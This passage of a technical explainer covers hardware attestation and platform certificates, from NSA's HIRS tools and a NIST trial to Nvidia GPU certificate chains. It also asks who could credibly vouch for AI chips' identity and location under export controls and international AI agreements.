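The verifier accepts the recorded change only because it trusts the reseller's root. Otherwise, it would reject the delta and report the legitimate network card as a mismatch. But that trust also lets the reseller, or anyone who steals its signing key, make any swap look legitimate. A machine that passes through three companies may need three trusted issuers, and a single dishonest issuer can hide a change.

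The counterfeit drive passes because the verifier compares text, and none of the text is secret. A counterfeiter can copy the details from the original drive's label, or from the platform certificate if the maker stores the certificate on the machine. The remedy is to give the drive its own private key, which stays inside it, and require the drive to sign a challenge with that key. A counterfeit that has only the copied serial number would then fail the check.

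The same weakness affects the machine as a whole. An attacker who controls the software on a different computer could report the expected list and forward the TPM's challenges to the real server. The buyer can make this much harder at delivery by booting the machine from their own software, though that software still gets some information from the machine's firmware. This attack is harder to rule out later, when the server is running its own operating system, which may be compromised.

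### The NSA's tools and the NIST trial

NSA publishes two open-source tools for platform certificates. PACCOR creates and signs the certificates, while HIRS (Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up) checks them and acts as an attestation CA. A program on the machine collects details of its parts and sends them to the HIRS server with the EK and platform certificates. NSA's *Attestation Certificate Authority (ACA) and TPM Provisioning* explains that the server checks both certificate chains and compares each part's maker, model and serial number with those listed in the platform certificate. The server can be set to issue an attestation certificate only if every check passes. The platform certificate covers the hardware, so HIRS checks firmware against a separate signed list of expected values, according to NSA's documentation.

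NSA describes HIRS as a prototype for testing and development, not for production. NSA was still adding support for version 2.0 certificates to HIRS when PACCOR could already create version 2.1 certificates. According to NSA's *Profile Matrix*, these included certificates signed with ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature algorithm. PACCOR still produces version 1.1 certificates by default, although NSA recommends 2.1 for new work.

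Using equipment from several makers, the US standards agency NIST tried the whole process, from creating the certificates to checking machines on delivery and again in use. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which is part of NIST's practice guide SP 1800-34. The team began with laptops and later added servers. At first it had to make the certificates for the Dell and HP laptops itself, using PACCOR, but in the second phase both companies supplied laptops with certificates already installed.

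| Machines | Who signed | Where the buyer got the certificate | Checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell laptops | Dell | A partition on the laptop's drive | HIRS |
| HP Inc. laptops | HP Inc. | A partition on the laptop's drive | HIRS |
| Dell server | Dell | The server's management controller | Dell's own |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) server | A demonstration CA at HPE | Secure storage in the server | HPE's own, open source |
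| Laptops and a server in Intel's programme | Intel | Intel's website | Intel's own |

In Intel's programme, the company that built the computer collected the data and uploaded it to Intel, which signed it. A buyer of a Lenovo laptop therefore relied on Lenovo for an accurate inventory and on Intel for the signature.

The makers also handled later changes differently. For the laptops checked with HIRS, the team used delta certificates, which Diamond and colleagues expected the machine's owner to issue in most cases. In Intel's programme, the owner's administrator uploaded the new configuration and Intel generated a new certificate. Dell's technicians recorded changes to servers and Dell signed the new list. If the original issuer signs again, the verifier doesn't need to add another root to its list, but the new certificate is reliable only if the change was reported accurately. Intel relied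 solely on the administrator's upload.

The checks caught the mismatches the team created. The check in Intel's tool failed, as it should, when the team supplied a different machine's parts file or the wrong platform certificate. To test HIRS, the team changed a virtual machine's virtual hardware, and the monitoring system flagged the change. These tests show that the comparison works when the machine reports its parts accurately. The team did not try a part with a copied serial number, and Diamond and colleagues state that the project was not a "red-team exercise", in which testers play the attacker.

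The trial also tested other features that could help detect counterfeit parts. Seagate supplied three hard drives with their own keys and certificates. Intel's tool checked each drive's certificate up to Seagate's root and sent the drive a challenge to sign. The challenge was a predictable timestamp, so someone with temporary access to the real drive could in principle have collected signatures for future times and loaded them into a fake. A separate check of the drive's firmware used 16 random bytes, which prevents this. HP's laptops had a sensor that detected cover removal, and when the team removed the cover, the laptop locked itself until an administrator released it. Such a sensor can catch a swap regardless of what the new part reports about itself.

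### What a buyer can order

Dell sells platform certificates under the name Secured Component Verification. Dell's *What is Secured Component Verification on Cloud and on Device* describes two versions for PCs. In both, the factory records the PC's parts and signs the certificate. With the cloud version, software on the PC sends its data to Dell, and the buyer sees the result on a website. With the on-device version, the buyer gets the certificate and can check it without Dell's service.

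According to Dell's *How to Use Secured Component Verification (on Cloud)*, the cloud version covers a machine for 30 days from receipt, or until someone changes the parts or the BIOS. If a reseller receives the machine first, the 30 days apply to the reseller, and Dell takes no responsibility for the parts while the machine travels from the reseller to the buyer. A reseller's delta certificate would cover that period.

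The on-device version has no such limit, but the buyer has to run the verifier. Dell's *How to Validate Secured Component Verification (on Device) Certificates* directs buyers to HIRS, the tool that NSA does not intend for production. Dell supports its servers better. In the NIST trial, Dell's own tool checked the server without a network connection. Before comparing parts, the tool made the management controller prove that it held the certificate's private key, so a certificate copied to another server would fail.

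Dell supplies these certificates to customers who order them, whereas the Trusted Computing Group expects every TPM maker to issue EK certificates. Dell's data sheet lists large companies and the US federal government as the main customers, and Dell's *How to Keep Device Trust Close to the Vest* says the product fits the US Defense Department's guidance on testing hardware at delivery. *Platform Security Services Overview* (Cabre, Chaudhari and Chowdhury, March 2023) promoted a service meant to speed up adoption.

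Smaller builders can issue platform certificates too, since the tools are free. Puget Systems' *Component Integrity Certificate* describes a paid service that creates a separate CA for each computer. Someone who steals one CA's key can forge certificates only under that CA. But a customer with 200 of these computers must install 200 CA certificates and get each one through a channel that an attacker who intercepted the computer could not also control.

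## Who could vouch for AI chips

A counterfeit part can pass an inventory check by copying a genuine serial number. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly set up non-working replicas of servers containing AI chips, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to hide from inspectors that the real servers had already gone to China in breach of US export controls. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers only as a first screen, then switching a chip on and having it prove its identity cryptographically. To do this, the chip needs a private key, and the inspector needs a reason to believe the key belongs to a genuine chip.

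### Why governance proposals need a chip with an identity

One use for such a key is checking where an exported chip is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

```
distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2
```

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km of the landmark. Any computer in that range could have replied, so the signature is needed to tie the result to a particular chip. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. In their plan, manufacturers such as Nvidia and AMD would put the keys in the chips and also run the landmarks.

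A second use is licensing. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module that stops an AI chip from working unless it has a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues from the same month, also proposes licensing. The chip stores the licensor's public key to recognise a real licence, and the licensor needs to know the chip's identity, because a licence not tied to a specific chip would unlock all of them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adds that a licence can specify a minimum firmware version, which forces owners to install updates. The licence can reach the chip by any channel, so the chip need not be online.

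Chips could also sign statements about their work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates stating that a data centre produced a given AI model with specific code and data. A country could show these certificates to another to prove that it was keeping to an agreement.

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip with a second, smaller "guarantee processor" that monitors the chip and signs claims about its use. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the signing key. The power to set the chip's rules could belong to its owner alone, to a group of states, or to anyone in between. The supply chain would have to satisfy "all relevant parties", a much harder condition than any TPM maker has had to meet.

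### What US law may require

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on these chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits count.

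Commerce could therefore choose inspections without requiring chips to sign anything. If it chose location signals, it would also have to decide whose certificates to accept.

The industry's position is unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

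In November, senators were considering the act and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export-control bills, and that the text might appear within days.

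### How Nvidia certifies a data-centre GPU

Nvidia already certifies the identity of its data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. It does so for confidential computing, which is meant to hide a cloud customer's code and data from the company running the server. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security analysis, traces a chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | Key it certifies | Signer | Where the verifier gets it |
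|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs the GPU's reports | The GPU's identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | The GPU's unique identity key | Nvidia's provisioner CA | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The provisioner CA's key | Nvidia's CA for that GPU model | Nvidia's driver |
| Model | The model CA's key | Nvidia's root | Nvidia's driver |
| Root | Nvidia's root key | Itself | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

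Each GPU has a secret fixed in its hardware fuses. At startup, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key, as with a firmware-limited EK. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

The verifier validates the chain and uses an online Nvidia service to check whether any of its certificates have been revoked. It then requests a report, which contains 64 records with hashes of the GPU's firmware and configuration. A second Nvidia service supplies signed lists of the expected values, and the verifier compares the records with them.

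The GPU's identity key can sign, as a server's EK may, so there is no need for credential activation.

Nvidia also has more control over its GPUs than any one company has over a server with a TPM. It designs the GPU, certifies its key, runs the revocation service and publishes the values that count as correct. In a server, these jobs are usually split between the TPM's maker, the server's maker and the firmware supplier.

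The TPM in the host server can't replace the GPU's own chain. If someone removed all the GPUs and shipped them abroad, the TPM would still pass credential activation. A platform certificate might list the missing GPUs, but only by details that a fake could copy. The GPU's chain identifies the GPU but not the server or country it is in. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a location check using mobile networks, makes this point about Nvidia's attestation service. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, and that Blackwell chips are expected to get it first.

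CNAS lists AMD, Intel and Apple alongside Nvidia as companies whose chips have many of the necessary features. Google remotely checks the chips in its own data centres, which protects Google against tampering. But a government that wanted to check Google would need evidence that did not depend on Google's signature.

### An AI device whose builder must find a signer

Nvidia leaves others to sign the EK certificates for Jetson, its line of small computers for robots and other AI devices. Jetson can run a firmware TPM, but the TPM has no EK certificate until someone provides one. Nvidia's *fTPM Provisioning* assigns this job to the "fTPM vendor", which can be the company that builds the device, the customer that deploys it or a specialist service. The vendor needs a CA that the major cloud providers recognise.

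The vendor generates a random 256-bit secret, called KDK0, for each device and has the factory burn it into the device's fuses. Both the vendor's tools and the device can then derive the endorsement seed:

```
Silicon_ID = KDF(KDK0, serial number)
fTPM_Seed  = KDF(Silicon_ID, constant)
Root_Seed  = KDF(fTPM_Seed, second constant)
EPS        = KDF(Root_Seed, serial number, EPS_Seed)
```

EPS is the endorsement primary seed. EPS_Seed is another random number, which the vendor stores in an encrypted file on the device. The vendor can work out the endorsement key (EK) before the device exists, so its certificate authority (CA) can sign the certificates in advance.

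This is convenient for the factory, but anyone who keeps both random numbers can recreate the EK in software and impersonate the device. Nvidia tells vendors to discard KDK0 after use, but a verifier can't tell from the certificate whether they did.

The tools come with a simulated CA for testing, which the vendor has to replace before production. The sample certificate gives the TPM maker's identifier as 4D534654, the character codes for "MSFT", so a vendor that forgot to change it would issue certificates naming Microsoft as the maker.

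### When the owner is the suspect

Attestation usually protects a machine's owner or customer from someone else. In export control, the owner may be the one cheating, with physical access to the machine, plenty of time and a motive. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack, TEE.fail. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and forged reports that passed as valid. The forged reports also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, which depends on the host processor, although the researchers extracted no key from the GPU.

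Intel and AMD responded that these features aren't meant to protect against such physical attacks. Nvidia doesn't claim that its confidential computing withstands sophisticated physical tampering either, as Petrie and Aarne point out. That limit is defensible when a cloud company guards its own building and has no wish to attack its own servers, but it leaves a government checking a smuggler with little assurance. CNAS had already warned in 2024 that commercial security features would need hardening before anyone relied on them to enforce export controls.

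If an owner extracted a GPU's identity key, a computer in Singapore could answer location challenges while the GPU worked in China. Both the signature and the timing would pass. The issuer could revoke the certificate, but only after somebody noticed the fraud. The damage is limited because each extracted key can be used to impersonate only one chip. A smuggler with a thousand GPUs would need a thousand keys, whereas a thief who stole the signing CA's key could certify any number of nonexistent chips.

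Licences are less exposed to key theft. Copying a chip's key doesn't make the chip run, so the owner has to defeat the licence check inside it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes making this harder by putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip that each check for authorisation separately.

The flexHEG proposal is to put the chip in an enclosure that erases the key if someone tampers with it. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating for physical security under the FIPS 140 scheme. Nobody had publicly broken them, but it was unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state, and an enclosure for AI chips would have to let out far more heat than these devices do. A cheaper option is to combine inspections with an enclosure that shows signs of tampering. CNAS estimated that leading firms would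 need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security.

### Comparing the possible signers

Even a perfectly protected key is only as trustworthy as whoever certified it. A dishonest signer could certify a key that exists only in software, and the chip that supposedly holds the key could then be moved anywhere. It could also refuse to certify genuine chips, or revoke their certificates, to shut out a customer or a country. A government could order a signer to do either, and the signatures would look the same as any others.

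| Signer | What it can observe | Its incentives | Who could coerce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Each chip's key when the chip is provisioned | Sells the chips, but loses business if customers stop trusting its certificates | Its home government |
| Designer with an outside auditor | The same, plus the auditor's view of records and procedures | The auditor wants to keep its client and its reputation | The home government of either company |
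| Foundry | How many chips it made, but not necessarily their keys | Depends on the designer for orders | Its home government and any state it relies on |
| Server maker | Which chips went into which server, and the first buyer | Sells the servers | Its home government and those of its factories |
| Government | What companies report and inspectors find | Enforcement, but also its own strategic aims | Other states with leverage over it |
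| Several signers together | Whatever each can check for itself | Depends on how far their interests conflict | Anyone who can pressure enough of them |

Nvidia already vouches for the chips it designs and can connect each key to a physical chip during manufacture, so leaving the job to the designer would require no new institution. However, an export check would rely on Nvidia for evidence against its own customers. Nvidia also has to obey US law, so a foreign buyer could reasonably worry about what the US government might order Nvidia to sign or revoke.

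An outside auditor would make secret cheating harder. GlobalSign's audit of STMicroelectronics' signing operation shows that chip companies can accept outside audits. An auditor of AI chips could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips leaving the foundry. If Nvidia had certified 1,000,000 keys but received only 950,000 chips, it would have to explain the extra 50,000 keys. But the count would still match if Nvidia left some real chips uncertified and gave their certificates to software keys. To catch that, the auditor would have to test finished chips, and GlobalSign doesn't vouch for individual chips. Avellar and Grunewald want the US government to accredit private auditors for export checks, but no such system exists yet.

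A foundry or server maker could add evidence that the designer doesn't control. The foundry knows how many chips it made, and the server maker knows where they went next. But both face commercial pressure, and the Super Micro indictment is a reason for caution about relying on server makers, since the accused included an executive and a senior employee of the company. A server maker's signature is therefore more useful as a second record to compare with the designer's than as a replacement for it.

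A government has the strongest interest in catching diverted chips, and it can prosecute people who lie to it. CNAS proposes letting a regulator issue operating licences, but to certify the chips themselves, officials would have to be present in the factory or rely on the manufacturer's word. The US export-control agency also has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Foreign customers might object more to a certificate from the US government than to one from Nvidia, since the government could revoke it in a dispute.

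Requiring several signatures prevents any one party from forging a certificate. If there are *n* signers and any *k* of them are enough, then

```
dishonest signers needed to forge a certificate  = k
refusals needed to block one                     = n − k + 1
```

If three signers must all agree, forgery takes three dishonest signers, but any one of them can block a genuine chip. If any two are enough, forging and blocking each take two. The extra signatures add little if the signers all rely on the same spreadsheet from Nvidia instead of each having its own way to check the chip, or if one government can give orders to all of them.

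Some researchers propose identifying a chip by tiny physical differences instead of relying on a signer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses variations in a GPU's memory timing and needs no key from the manufacturer. This could help expose a substitute that has a stolen key. But someone has to measure the genuine chip first and keep an honest record, so the verifier must still trust that person.

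### Signing between rival states

For export controls, only the exporting government needs to trust the signer. Under an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development, both countries would need to trust the certificates, including those for Chinese AI chips such as Huawei's.

TPMs show that countries can share technical standards without being able to trust each other's manufacturers. Nationz, a Chinese company, makes TPMs to the Trusted Computing Group's specifications, and the group's EK profile includes a standard template for SM2, China's national elliptic-curve algorithm. An American verifier can check an SM2 signature as reliably as any other, but can't check whether Nationz would refuse an order from the Chinese government to certify a false key. A Chinese verifier has the same problem with Nvidia and the US government. If each country certified its own chips,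 inspectors would have to rely on certificates from the country they were inspecting.

A neutral body could sign instead, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find one that every major power trusted with so much authority. They want the hardware to serve as the neutral party, using an open design that both sides can examine. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting guarantee processors from several manufacturers in the same device and comparing their outputs. With three processors, the device could follow the majority, so one dishonest manufacturer could not falsify a result. They acknowledge that a compromised processor might still sabotage the chip.

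Both countries could also scan a random sample of finished processors for differences from the published design. If 1% of processors had a hidden modification, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. A scan can't reveal whether the factory kept copies of the keys, so each processor could generate its own key with inspectors from both countries present, and both countries could sign the certificate. Either country could then hold up production by refusing to sign.

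*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that more secure chips would add at least two years to the time needed, including time for each side to make sure the other had not planted a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne think the network card may offer a shortcut. It connects an AI chip to the rest of the data centre, and a third party could build it. A card with a guarantee processor could be fitted to existing machines, including those in countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips.
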